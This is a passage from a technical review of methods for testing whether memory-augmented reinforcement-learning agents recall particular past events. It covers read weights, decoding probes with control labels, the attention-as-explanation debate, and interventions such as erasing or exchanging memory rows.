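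The algorithm looks for periods when a head's key strength is above 2, ignoring steps at which the most heavily read row is recent. In each period it takes the step $t'$ with the highest strength and changes the earlier rewards:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}(t)\, \hat{V}_{t'+1} \qquad \text{for } t < t' - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\hat{V}_{t'+1}$ is the agent's prediction of future reward just after the read, and $\alpha$ is 0.9. With $\gamma = 0.96$, only steps more than 25 steps before the read receive anything. If the agent predicts 8 points and the head puts 0.05 on the row from step 40, that step gets an extra $0.9 \times 0.05 \times 8 = 0.36$ points. (One formula in the supplement has the inequality the wrong way round, but the algorithm listings are correct.)

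With value transport, the agent learned to look for the square. Without it, the agent scored about 4.5 points in the final phase, not far above the 3.25 expected from guessing. This is some evidence that the reads recalled useful parts of the past throughout training as well as in the plotted run.

This is weaker evidence that the reads picked out the exact moment. The predicted reward is higher in runs where the agent saw the square, so even reads spread evenly over the first phase would deliver more reward in those runs, which could be enough to reinforce the search. The plot of read weights along the agent's path is therefore still needed to show which moments the agent recalled.

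Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee a focused read. At a strength of 2, a row with a similarity of 0.9 gets only 9 per cent of the weight if the other 49 rows each have a similarity of 0.1.

In another task, the agent has to pick up a key in the first phase to open a door in the last. When it reaches the last phase, it should walk to the door whether or not it has the key, so even correctly recalling the key doesn't affect what it should do next. It still learned to read memories from the first phase, because whether it has the key determines how much reward it should predict.

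In the original version of Hung and colleagues' task, the key and the door were both black. When they changed the key to blue, the agent learned just as easily, so memory retrieval evidently didn't depend on the two having the same colour. This is one of the few direct checks on visual similarity, although it measured success at the task and not the read weights.

Strong reads sometimes assigned credit where it wasn't useful. On a navigation task where the agent repeatedly returns to a goal, value transport slightly reduced the final score. Hung and colleagues had added a small penalty for high key strengths to discourage unnecessary transport. A strong read therefore doesn't always mean that the earlier event caused the later reward.

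### Memory changes in a maze planner

In *Memory Augmented Control Networks*, Khan, Zhang and colleagues (2017) combined a DNC with a planning module for mazes the agent can only partly see. The module approximates value iteration, which repeatedly updates each cell's value from its neighbours' values. It works on the visible area and passes its results to the DNC's LSTM controller. The network learns by imitating the shortest paths found by a search algorithm.

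In one test, the agent has to explore a tunnel to its dead end and then come back out. Each stretch of tunnel looks the same on the way in and out, but the correct action is different. After training on tunnels 20 units long, the network handled tunnels of up to 330 units. A version with the same memory but no planning module turned around after about 20 units, as if it had learned a fixed distance.

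Khan and colleagues plotted the contents of the external memory, which had 32 rows of 8 numbers. The contents stayed constant as the agent went into the tunnel, then changed when it saw the dead end, again when it left the tunnel, and again when it turned towards the goal. An untrained DNC writes at every step, so the long constant stretches probably reflect training. But the view also changes when the dead end appears and when the agent leaves the tunnel, so the network may have been responding to any new view. A tunnel with irrelevant marks on its walls would test this.

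The plots show changes to the store but not what the agent read, so they can't establish that it read a record of the dead end on its way out. It could have kept a single bit meaning "turn back", in the store or in its LSTM state. A version of the agent with only an LSTM also took paths as short as the search algorithm's in tunnels of 32 and 64 units, so the task doesn't require an episodic record.

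### One event or a kind of event

An agent might recall one particular time it ate a red ball, or a mixture of all the times it did. Either would work in MERLIN's object-value task, because a red ball has the same value throughout the run. A read that matches the same object therefore shows at most that the agent recalled the right category. In the card game and the T-maze, the agent usually needs only one earlier sighting. The category then contains only one useful memory, so the results can't distinguish recalling that particular event from recalling the category.

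Content lookup makes it hard to single out one of several similar events. If rows from two encounters have similarities of 0.90 and 0.88 to the key, the key strength must be about 110 for the first row to get nine times the weight of the second. The agent could tell the encounters apart more easily if the rows also contained something that differed between them, such as the place or the time.

The agent that Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards mental time travel*, built comes closer to separating the two. Its memory divides the past into chunks of fixed length and stores each chunk with a summary, which is the average of its vectors. To read, the network scores the summaries, selects the best $k$ chunks and attends to the individual steps within them:

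$$\text{read} = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} R_i \cdot \text{Attention}(q, C_i),$$

where $q$ is the query, $C_i$ is a chunk and $R_i$ is its share of the attention over summaries. Storing whole stretches of time is useful because an event may not be recognisable from any single step. In one task, the agent watches up to eight figures dance for 16 steps each and then has to go to the one that performed a named dance. With eight dances and short gaps, it was right 98.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25.2 per cent for an LSTM and 12.5 per cent for guessing.

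Lampinen and colleagues examined the agent's attention in a word-learning task. The agent learned names for new objects, completed an unrelated task and then had to find one of the objects by name. In a longer test, the agent went through four such rounds. It had to find an object named in the same round in each of the first three, but in the fourth it unexpectedly had to find one named in the first round.

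In all four layers, the agent attended more to the first chunk of round one when asked about round one than when asked about round three. The chunk was older when the round-one question came, so a preference for recent chunks would have had the opposite effect. The four learning phases are events of the same kind, and the question made the agent attend more to the relevant one. Of the results here, this is the best evidence for recall of one event among several similar ones.

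The chunk usually contained most of the learning phase, so attention to it doesn't show which object the agent recalled. The agent's choices give some evidence of this, because the wrong objects in the final question came from the same phase as the right one. It chose correctly in 93 of 100 runs, and the attention analysis covers those 93. However, a bug gave these agents a much longer window of ordinary attention than intended, so they may have got some of the information without the chunked memory. Retrained agents still scored 82.8 per cent in a similar four-round test without the unrelated tasks.

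Each word in this test also has different content, so the agent can find the right phase without knowing when it happened. None of these experiments includes two events that look the same and differ only in time. The open and shut door from the first section would be a suitable case, with a cue that specifies the first or second visit. An agent with episodic records should switch its read from one visit to the other when the cue changes. If it always retrieves the latest visit or a mixture of the two, it may know the door's current state but hasn't shown that it can recall a particular visit.

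Long retention doesn't show that an agent recalls a particular past event. Cherepanov and colleagues report that ELMUR always succeeded in T-mazes with corridors of up to a million steps, or 100,000 times its attention window. Each layer would update its store about 100,000 times in the longest corridor. With 100 rows, that is about 1,000 updates per row, and if each update replaced only 1 per cent of the row's content, about 0.004 per cent of the original vector would remain. Unless the updates replaced almost nothing, the network must have kept rewriting the cue. It retained the cue's meaning, but probably not through a row that still recorded the event.

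Even an untouched record may acquire another use, like the gridworld entries that came to encode the goal's direction. In tree-shaped mazes, Fang and Rajan found that stored moves came to encode whether they lay on the route from the root of the tree to the goal. A model that reads one of these moves may therefore be retrieving that result rather than the experience of making the move.

Some recent agents are designed to use memory for more than recalling single events. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* uses "episodic memory" for experiences that an agent keeps across sessions, and describes a system that retrieves them by matching the current situation to structures derived from past trajectories. *Robo-Cortex* (2026) describes a navigation agent that uses its memory to derive strategies it can apply elsewhere. Testing such an agent's recall of a particular event requires a log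 that records whether each retrieved item is an original observation or a rule drawn from several.

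## Decoding what the stored rows contain

Read weights show which rows an agent retrieves, but finding out what those rows contain takes a decoder, trained on runs where the simulator's log gives the right answer. A common choice is logistic regression. For a row $m$ and a yes-or-no question, such as whether the indicator was green, it computes

$$P(\text{green} \mid m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot m + b)}}.$$

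Training adjusts the vector $a$ and the number $b$, usually with a penalty that keeps the entries of $a$ small. The agent's weights stay fixed.

### Choosing the target, the split and the baseline

A decoding target needs to specify a time as well as a quantity, because a row can gain information after it is first written. The agent's position when it wrote the row and the direction from there to the goal are separate targets, and the row may gain the second only later, as can happen in the retroactive half of MERLIN's rows. Directions also need care because headings of 179 and −179 degrees are almost the same but differ by 358 as numbers. Fang and Rajan therefore trained one decoder for the sine and another for the cosine, then calculated the angle from the two.

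An agent that faces a tile for 20 steps writes 20 nearly identical rows. If a random split puts 15 of them in the training set and 5 in the test set, the decoder can score well just by recognising the maze. Each episode should therefore go entirely into one set, and if mazes recur, all episodes from the same maze should go into the same set. The test set may have far fewer independent labels than rows. Shchendrigin and colleagues ran 128 episodes per trained agent and kept a quarter of them for testing. If a fact stays the same throughout an episode, those 32 episodes supply only 32 independent labels, and the score of a decoder that guesses between two answers has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

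The simplest baseline always predicts the most frequent answer. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) uses it in an environment where memory helps to predict the next location only at a fork. At the fork, the baseline was wrong 46 per cent of the time for one recurrent agent, and a decoder trained on the agent's memory was wrong 17 per cent. For an agent without memory, the decoder only matched the baseline. Averaging over all locations would have hidden this difference between the agents, because the corridors always work the same way and bring the error down to at most 5 per cent for every agent.

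A harder baseline trains the same decoder on what the agent can currently observe. For a navigation agent, the decoder would receive the current view, position and time step. *Why2Speak* (2026), which examines language-model policies that can decline to act, reports that the input text alone explained much of what had looked like an early decision inside the model. It also used separate data to choose which layer to report, since the best of many layers will look good partly by luck. Picking the most decodable of 1,350 rows calls for the same precaution.

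### Control labels

A powerful decoder can memorise its inputs, and its score then reflects the decoder more than the rows. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on the internal vectors of a language model. They trained decoders to predict each word's part of speech, then trained them again after giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech. They called the difference between the two accuracies the decoder's selectivity.

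| Decoder | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large decoder gained only 0.1 points on the real task, but it could learn almost any labelling. Dropout, a popular way to limit such decoders, did not reliably help.

For a memory, the control labels should depend on whatever the decoder could recognise instead of the target, which in an append-only store is often the row number. If an agent tends to eat good objects early in a run and bad ones late, for example, a decoder could predict an object's value from any trace of the time step in the row. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two controls for a similar problem in language models, and both carry over directly.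 One gives all vectors at the same position a single random label, so a decoder can succeed only by recovering the position. The other shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which keeps any link between position and label but removes the link between content and label. If the decoder predicts the real labels better than the shuffled ones, it is using something besides the time step.

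Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that success on random labels does not guarantee that the decoder learned the control task itself, because the vectors may already contain the information needed to solve it. For example, if a row clearly encodes its time step, a decoder can easily learn labels assigned by time step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

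When the target is a location, the experimenter can compare errors instead of accuracies. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values ten times, retrains the decoder each time and reports

$$1 - \frac{\text{error with real targets}}{\text{error with shuffled targets}}.$$

If a decoder places the agent to within 1.5 cells on average, and the shuffled version to within 5 cells, the result is 0.7.

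### Rows, read vectors and the controller

The same fact may be present in the store, in what the agent reads from it and in the LSTM state, so the experimenter should train a separate decoder for each. Shchendrigin and colleagues did this with an agent that has an LSTM and a memory of ten rows. At every step, the agent writes a linear function of the LSTM state to the rows. The vector it reads goes to the action network along with the LSTM state, but never back into the LSTM.

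The test maze had 20 corridors, each 50 steps long. Each corridor began with a new cue showing which way to turn at the end. The test used linear decoders at the junctions to recover the current cue and the previous corridor's cue, which no longer mattered. The figures below are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracies for the two possible answers, so guessing scores 0.5 even if one answer is more common.

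| Decoder's input | Current cue | Previous cue |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM state | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| All ten rows, after the write | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Read vector | 0.60 | 0.54 |

A decoder given the whole store recovered the current cue almost perfectly, but a linear decoder found little trace of the cue in the vector the agent read at that step. Decoding the stored rows therefore shows what information is available to the agent, but not much about which information it reads.

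The LSTM state still contained the previous cue, even though it was useless to the agent. To check that the decoder was not using the current cue to predict the previous one, Shchendrigin and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each value of the current cue. These decoders still scored 0.99, compared with 0.48 with shuffled labels.

When a new cue appeared, a single write raised the store's decoding score for it from 0.52 to 0.99, and the score stayed at 0.94 or above along the corridor. The store may hold a recent copy of the cue rather than the original record. The agent writes at every step with weights that sum to one, so the ten rows receive the equivalent of 50 full writes over a 50-step corridor, and the LSTM state still carries the cue at each of those steps.

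A decoder can also fail because the encoding has changed. Shchendrigin and colleagues trained decoders on the LSTM state in 20-step corridors and tested them in 50-step ones. The decoder for the current cue scored 0.95, but the one for the previous cue fell to 0.52. A new previous-cue decoder trained on 50-step corridors scored 0.98, so the LSTM state still contained the information in a different form.

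### The DNC on the London Underground

The DNC of Graves and colleagues, though not a navigation agent, provides an unusually complete trace from writing a record to using it in an answer. It learned through supervised training on random graphs, then answered questions about part of the Underground map.

Each connection consists of a starting station, a destination, and a line with its direction. The network receives each of these as a three-digit number. In the published example, it works as follows:

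1. The network receives 18 connections between seven stations, one per step, and writes each to its own row.
2. It receives the question, which consists of a starting station (Victoria) and seven lines to follow, and stores these instructions too.
3. To answer, one read head follows the order of writing and retrieves the instructions one after another. The other head uses content lookup to find the matching connections.

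Graves and colleagues trained a logistic regression decoder on 40,000 write vectors to predict the connection in the input at the same step. The decoder had nine separate ten-way classifiers, one for each digit. They then applied it to the key of the content lookup and the contents of the row with the highest read weight, neither of which it had been trained on.

At the last step of the route, the network's search key decoded as "from Oxford Circus, eastbound on the Central line", with no destination. The row it retrieved decoded as the complete connection, including the destination, Tottenham Court Road.

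The rows contain the connections, as expected, since the network has to reproduce them in its answers. The key is more informative because it shows which part of the record the network was missing. It is reasonable to apply the decoder to a key because a content lookup works only if the key resembles the row. However, the trace is a single example, and the plots omit labels that did not occur in it, which makes the decoding look cleaner.

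Another experiment supports the interpretation that each row stores one connection. Graves and colleagues tested a network trained with 256 rows, using different numbers of rows and connections at test time. The network needed more rows to answer correctly when the graph had more connections. On random seven-step routes through a larger Underground map with 84 connections, it was right 98.8 per cent of the time.

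### How long a DNC needs to plan

Finding the shortest route is harder, because the question doesn't specify which lines to take. Graves and colleagues gave the network ten steps without input between the question and the answer. They suggest, based on a visualisation of its reads, that it explored outwards from both ends of the route until the two searches met.

In *DNCs Require More Planning Steps*, Shamshoum, Hodos and colleagues (2024) tested whether ten planning steps are enough. They compared networks that always had ten steps with networks that had as many steps as the size of the input, which in this task was the number of connections. Both trained on graphs with at most 75 connections. The networks whose planning steps scaled with the input did much better on larger graphs.

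The two kinds of network also responded differently to changes in planning time. A network of one kind, trained with ten planning steps, worked only when it had roughly 5 to 15 at test time. In the other kind, accuracy stayed low until planning time reached a threshold close to the number of connections, then stayed high even with many more steps. Shamshoum and colleagues conclude that this kind of network finishes its search and holds the answer in memory until it has to respond. Networks that failed to generalise did not show this plateau, but training with a random number of extra steps could produce it.

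During planning, the contents of the store may change from connections to a finished route while no new input arrives. Training decoders at each planning step would show when and where the route becomes readable. The accuracy curves alone cannot show where, because the controller is an LSTM and could hold part of the answer itself.

Shamshoum and colleagues also plotted the search on the graph. They used the write weighting to identify the row that stored each connection, then coloured each connection by its row's read weight during planning. If the network overwrites a row with a partial result, such a plot will still show reads of that row as reads of the original connection.

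### A plan in the block puzzle

The DNC that Graves and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning stored a result before needing it. Its task was a puzzle with up to six numbered blocks on a three-by-three board. The agent first received several goals, each labelled with a letter and consisting of constraints such as "block 6 below block 2". It received one constraint per step and couldn't yet move any blocks. The program then picked one goal at random, and the agent had to rearrange the blocks to satisfy it.

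To test whether the memory held a plan, Graves and colleagues ran 800 episodes. In each, they identified the rows that received a read weight above 0.01 when the program announced the chosen goal. They averaged the contents of these rows, as of the agent's last write to each, into a single vector. These writes occurred up to about 60 steps before the first move. They then trained a logistic regression decoder to predict the agent's first five actions from this vector. Because each episode contributed only one vector, no episode appeared in both the training and test data in any of the 100 random splits.

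The decoder predicted the first action with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 17 per cent for predicting from action frequencies and 14 per cent for guessing uniformly among the agent's seven possible actions. Graves and colleagues conclude that the network had settled on a plan by the time it wrote the goal. The program had not yet chosen a goal, so the network must usually have prepared a first move for each goal it might choose.

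A decoder trained directly on the board and the constraints would have been a stronger baseline. The first move depends on both, and the agent could see both as it wrote, so this decoder might beat 17 per cent even if the memory held no plan. It would have to get close to 89 per cent to explain the result, which seems unlikely for a linear decoder in a puzzle that requires planning, but Graves and colleagues do not report this comparison. The result also does not show whether the agent later retrieved the stored move or worked it out again.

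### MERLIN's object values and instructions

A row may contain information about events that happened after the agent wrote it. In MERLIN's object-value task, Wayne and colleagues took the row from three steps before the agent first ate an object and tried to decode whether the object was good or bad. With 25,000 examples and five-fold cross-validation, logistic regression was 93 per cent accurate using the retroactive half of the row and 63 per cent accurate using the state variable.

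The decoder's score of 63 per cent is inflated because, as Wayne and colleagues point out, a trained agent eats more good objects than bad ones. The agent can't know an object's value the first time it approaches, since the program assigns values at random in each run. If 63 per cent of the examples were good, a decoder that always answered "good" would get the same score. The 93 per cent score should also be compared with this 63 per cent baseline, against which the decoder removes 30 of the 37 points of error, or about 81 per cent.

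The retroactive half does well largely by design, because it sums later state variables and training makes each of them encode the latest reward. The agent eats the object three steps after writing the row and observes the reward one step later. The state variable from that last step enters the sum with a weight of $0.04 \times 0.96^3 \approx 0.035$, which is evidently enough for the decoder. The agent did not have to learn to attach the value to the earlier view, because the program did that.

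Wayne and colleagues also decoded instructions that were no longer visible. For the first five steps, the agent saw a command to fetch an object of a given colour from a room of a given colour. There were 13 object colours and 7 room colours, so a random guess would be right about 1 per cent of the time. Each time step had its own decoder with one hidden layer of 50 units. The decoder's inputs were the predictor's LSTM state (512 numbers) and the predictor's three reads (1,200 numbers). On 1,500 held-out episodes, the decoders could recover the instruction throughout the episode.

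MERLIN's training did not directly require it to retain the instruction after the text disappeared, since its text decoder had to reconstruct the instruction only while it was visible. A decoder's score on the store and the LSTM combined can't show which one contained the instruction, so Wayne and colleagues also trained decoders on each separately. Once the agent has acted on the instruction and stands in the blue room facing a red object, a decoder could infer much of the instruction from the view alone. The best test of memory is therefore the period after the text disappears and before the agent commits to a room. A decoder trained on the current image would show when that period ends.

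### A transformer that computes in its memory

Fang and Rajan provide the most detailed evidence that stored records can become part of a computation. They used supervised learning on optimal actions to train a transformer that receives a record of exploratory moves and then chooses an action at a query location. The transformer's weights do not change in a new maze.

The program gives each move its own memory token, a vector that combines the starting location, the action, the next location and the reward. These tokens play a role similar to stored rows, though they are not in a separate store, because the query retrieves information from them by attention. At each of the three layers, the network also updates every memory token using the tokens before it, so later versions of a move's token can contain information from other moves.

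Memory tokens can't attend to the query, so anything they contain must have come from the exploration alone, before the network had information about where it would have to act.

The decoders had to work across mazes, and each location's appearance was a random code of ten numbers that changed from maze to maze, so a decoder couldn't learn that a particular code meant "top left corner". Fang and Rajan used 600 mazes and kept a tenth of them for testing. In the gridworld, they took the mazes from the transformer's training set, which had 21 goal locations, instead of its test set, which had two. With only two goals, a decoder could have estimated the direction of the goal fairly well from position alone.

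#### Directions in the gridworld

In five-by-five grids, linear decoders could recover the query's position to within one cell by the second layer, as well as the direction of the goal. The decoders could also recover both from the memory tokens.

Fang and Rajan also tested a successful decoder against a rival target. The expected future reward at a location, discounted by the number of moves to the goal, seemed to be readable from the query token. But decoding worked better when they replaced the number of moves with the straight-line distance. For a goal three cells across and four cells up, the number of moves is 7 and the straight-line distance is 5. The apparent value signal therefore probably came from a map of the grid rather than a learned value function.

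To find out which tokens the decision depended on, the researchers blocked the query's attention to all moves involving a particular location, in one layer at a time. Blocking had little effect in the first and third layers. In the second, performance fell when they blocked locations near the query or the goal, but not those in between. This is evidence against a step-by-step search along the route at decision time. Fang and Rajan propose that the second layer compares the positions of the query and the goal, and that the network then moves toward the goal.

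The directions stored in the memory tokens may be a by-product in the gridworld. A token can draw only on earlier moves, so a token recorded before the network first found the goal can't contain the goal's direction. Yet the network performed equally well from locations it had seen only before the first reward, so it can't have relied entirely on directions stored with those locations.

#### Marked routes in the tree mazes

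The evidence that the network uses its stored results is stronger in the tree mazes. A full maze has 127 locations in seven levels, and the goal is always at the end of a branch. From almost everywhere, the best move is back towards the root. The agent should go down to the left or right only at the six locations on the route from the root to the goal. The network therefore needs information about whether it is on that route and, if so, which way to turn.

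One decoder could determine from the memory tokens whether a move lay on the route, in either direction, and another could recover the action that would undo the move. When an agent goes up from a left-hand branch, its record contains the action "up" but doesn't show that "left" would take it back. The network has to derive the reverse action and add it to the token.

Fang and Rajan then restricted what the query could read in the last layer. The output did not change when the query could attend only to moves involving its own location, only to moves on the route towards the goal, or only to moves on the route away from it. Performance fell when it could attend only to moves off the route. An upward move can supply the correct downward action only if the network uses the derived information, so this test supports the decoding results.

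The decoders also suggest how the marks arise. In early layers, they most accurately classified whether a move lay on the route for moves very close to the goal or very far from it. Accuracy at middle distances improved in later layers. Fang and Rajan interpret this as the network joining moves outwards from the goal.

The memory decoders used the latest record of each distinct move, on the assumption that later tokens contain more information. An earlier record of the same move could therefore contain less, even though the agent had the same experience both times.

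### Telling a record from a result

Suppose a decoder recovers "left" from a row that an agent wrote at a junction. The row may record that the agent saw the goal on the left, that it turned left, or that it worked out it should turn left next time. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs runs in which the goal's side, the turn taken and the turn planned for next time are not all the same.

It also helps to train decoders on the observation from the step when the agent wrote the row. If even a flexible decoder can't recover the fact from the observation, the fact must have come from somewhere else, such as an earlier read or a later update. If a flexible decoder can recover it from the observation but a linear one can't, and a linear decoder can recover it from the row, the network probably computed it from the observation. A planned move in the block puzzle would fit this second case,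 because the board and the goal already determine which moves are good.

The rune mazes of Shchendrigin and colleagues separate a stored cue from the decision it leads to. In one version, some runes also cancel the next rune or repeat the last one. At the junction, linear decoders recovered the original cue from the store with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but recovered the required turn with only 0.57, not far above chance. The store seems to have held the cue, and the agent seems to have combined it with the runes outside the store.

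But a linear decoder can miss a result that the agent is using. The action network in these agents receives a single vector that mixes the LSTM state and the read vector. On the episodes the agents solved, the action network must have got the correct turn from this vector every time, yet a linear decoder trained on those episodes reached only 0.89.

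## Testing whether behaviour depends on the memory

An agent can read the right record at the right moment and still choose its action on other grounds. La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2021), in *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, faced this problem with a simplified DNC in a T-maze. The agent sees a symbol at every step of a corridor, and a cue at the start indicates which symbol matters. They logged the step each memory row came from and checked whether a row from the relevant step was among the two most read. The match improved during training, as did the agent's reward.

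That correlation does not show that the agent used the row. The LSTM controller also received the symbol, and its output reaches the final layer alongside the read vectors. La Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the network could learn to ignore the memory for some decisions, and that it is hard to tell when this happens. To encourage the network to rely on its reads, they used dropout during training to randomly disable parts of the direct link from controller to output, but they consider the problem unsolved.

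In another test, the same kind of network chose between two endings for a short story. When given only the sentence it had read most, it repeated its original choice on 63.8 per cent of test stories, compared with 53.6 per cent when given only the sentence it had read least. But changing the input changes both the store and the controller, so this test can't show which of them carried the information.

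### The debate over attention as explanation

Language researchers have had a similar argument about attention, which weights the words of a text much as a read weighting weights rows. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied networks that use a bidirectional LSTM to turn each word into a vector, then base their answer on the attention-weighted average of those vectors. If the weights explained the answer, heavily weighted words should affect it most, and changing the weights should change it.

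Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently match a gradient-based measure of importance, and that changing the weights did not consistently change the output. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient-based measure was 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. It was about 0.65 for a simpler network that encoded each word separately. Shuffling the weights often barely changed the output, and an optimiser could often find very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. However, when the task was detecting diabetes from medical notes, shuffling did change the output for patients who had the disease. Jain and Wallace suggest that the predictions in those cases depend on a few telling words.

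They suspect that attention explains so little because the LSTM mixes information from the whole text into each word's vector. Stores have the same problem when agents copy information between rows. If thirty rows all contain "green", moving the read from one to another doesn't change the agent's behaviour, even if the agent depends entirely on its store.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also proposed checking whether a task needs attention. They trained networks with equal weights on every word and compared F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task. In their view, tasks like the news one can't settle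 whether attention explains anything.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained networks to imitate the original predictions while attending to different words. The networks could do this, although their attention could not diverge as freely as Jain and Wallace's method had suggested. Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the new weights were equally meaningful by using them to guide a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the imitators' weights. The original weights evidently contained information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter still concede that researchers should be wary of treating attention as the only faithful account of a decision.

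A navigation agent with an LSTM is harder to interpret than these text classifiers because it can bypass its reads, whereas all the information in the classifiers had to pass through the weighted average. The equal-weights test also works well for agents, though. If an agent retrained with equal weights on all written rows solves the maze just as often, the maze is a poor task for studying what the agent's reads do.

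More recent work has moved from examining weights to changing what the network computes, a shift that *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a transformer trained on a number theory problem attended most to the input positions for the primes 11 and 13. The study also used activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from another run. By that measure, the position for 31 mattered most, though it received almost no attention, and 11 was not in the top ten. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in a network that learns how much to draw on its earlier layers. One source had less than half the weight of another, but removing it had five times the effect.

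Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent in the models where they checked it. Two models showed no effect, a third may have got slightly worse, and the effects in the fourth roughly cancelled out. They conclude that these tokens contribute through what their vectors contain and not through how much attention they receive.

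The evidence for that conclusion is limited because the change was small. In one model, the average weight on such a position rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131. The increase was confirmed only at a distance of five tokens (words or pieces of words), but its effects were tested at 40 to 90. To show that an agent doesn't need a row, an experimenter has to change the read by much more than this.

### Interventions on a trained agent

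To test a trained agent, the experimenter freezes its weights and forks the run, as in the tests for recall, then continues one copy with a change and the other without. Five kinds of change are useful, but each can leave behaviour the same even when the agent uses its memory.

| Intervention | What the experimenter does | Why there might be no effect even if the agent uses its store |
|---|---|---|
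| Erase a row | Removes one record from all later reads | Another row contains a copy |
| Exchange rows between episodes | Puts in the matching row from a run with a different cue | The agent has already read the original |
| Force a read | Gives one chosen row all the weight | The agent gets the information through another head |
| Block writes | Leaves the store unchanged while the cue is in view | The agent writes the cue later, from its LSTM state |
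| Reset the controller | Replaces the LSTM state with one that lacks the cue | The agent recovers the cue from the store |

Even erasing a row is less simple than it sounds. One method is to set the row's weight to zero and rescale the others to sum to one, which changes the read vector from $r$ to

$$r' = \frac{r - w_i\,M(i)}{1 - w_i}.$$

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this method to remove steps from a language model's written reasoning. The method is approximate because later steps may already contain information from the removed one. Later rows in a store may likewise contain information from a removed row.

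Different methods of erasing a row give different reads. Suppose a row has a similarity of 0.9 to the key, nine other rows have 0.1, and the key strength is 5. The row gets 86 per cent of the weight. Removing it and rescaling the remaining weights gives the other nine rows 100 per cent. Filling it with zeros before the lookup leaves it with 6 per cent, because a similarity of 0 still earns some weight. Setting its weight to zero without rescaling leaves the other rows with only 14 per cent, so the agent receives an unusually short read vector. It might fail because it has never seen such an input, even if it did not need the row.

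Exchanging rows avoids this problem because the replacement is a record the agent itself wrote. It also allows a more specific prediction. An agent that loses a record could behave in any way, but one that relies on a "green" row should go to the other goal when the experimenter replaces that row with a "blue" one.

Forcing the agent to read a record tests whether it can use that record, not whether it normally does. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar test for a language model, in which four attention heads are forced to attend only to a sentence's subject or only to a distracting noun, and the effect is compared with that of forcing four randomly chosen heads. If the external memory has several read heads, the experimenter can likewise compare the effect of forcing the head of interest with that of forcing the others.

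Where the experimenter intervenes in the network also matters. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that researchers studying language models often mistakenly zero part of an attention layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads, which removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. In a navigation agent, the experimenter should change a head's read vector before the next layer combines it with anything else.

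### Measuring the effect

The most sensitive measure is the change in action probabilities at the next decision. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability of action $a$ without the intervention and $\pi'(a)$ the probability with it, their total variation distance is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a |\pi'(a) - \pi(a)|.$$

$D$ is 0 if the probabilities are the same and 1 if the two versions of the agent share no possible action. Jain and Wallace used the same measure for changes in their networks' predictions. The experimenter should also let both runs continue and compare the routes, the goals reached and the total reward. The agent may correct its course after a step with a large $D$ and reach the same outcome, and a small $D$ at each of fifty steps can lead it somewhere else.

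Almost any large change to a network's internal vectors will affect its behaviour somewhat, so these numbers need a comparison. The obvious control is to change a row that should not matter, such as a view of a plain wall, by the same distance $\|M'(i) - M(i)\|$. This control is weak if the agent hardly reads that row, because the read vector will then hardly change. A stricter control changes the read vector itself by an equal distance $\|r' - r\|$, using an irrelevant difference such as the pattern on a wall. If changing the wall pattern alters the action as much as changing the indicator's colour, the agent may be reacting to the disturbance rather than the colour.

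The experimenter can choose which rows to test by multiplying each row's read weight by the length of its vector, as *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) does for attention. An empty row then scores zero whatever its read weight. The test set should also include some low-scoring rows, since short vectors can still have large effects.

### A hypothetical test in the indicator maze

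Suppose an agent with an LSTM controller and an append-only store passes a green indicator at steps 2 to 4 and meets the red goal at step 60. It walks on to the goal with probability 0.95. The experimenter also runs the same maze with a blue indicator and makes the agent repeat the actions from the green run, so that the two runs differ only in the indicator's colour.

Just before step 60 of the green run, the experimenter changes the store, the controller or both. The exception is blocking writes, which has to happen earlier, at steps 2 to 4. The table shows the predicted probability that the agent still walks to the red goal, depending on where it keeps the colour. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that the reset removes only the colour and that an agent without the colour will guess.

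| Intervention | Rows 2–4 only | Row 40, copied from rows 2–4 | LSTM state only | Rows 2–4 and LSTM state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Exchange rows 30–32 (control) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Erase rows 2–4 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Exchange rows 2–4 with the blue run | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Uncertain |
| Exchange the whole store | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Uncertain |
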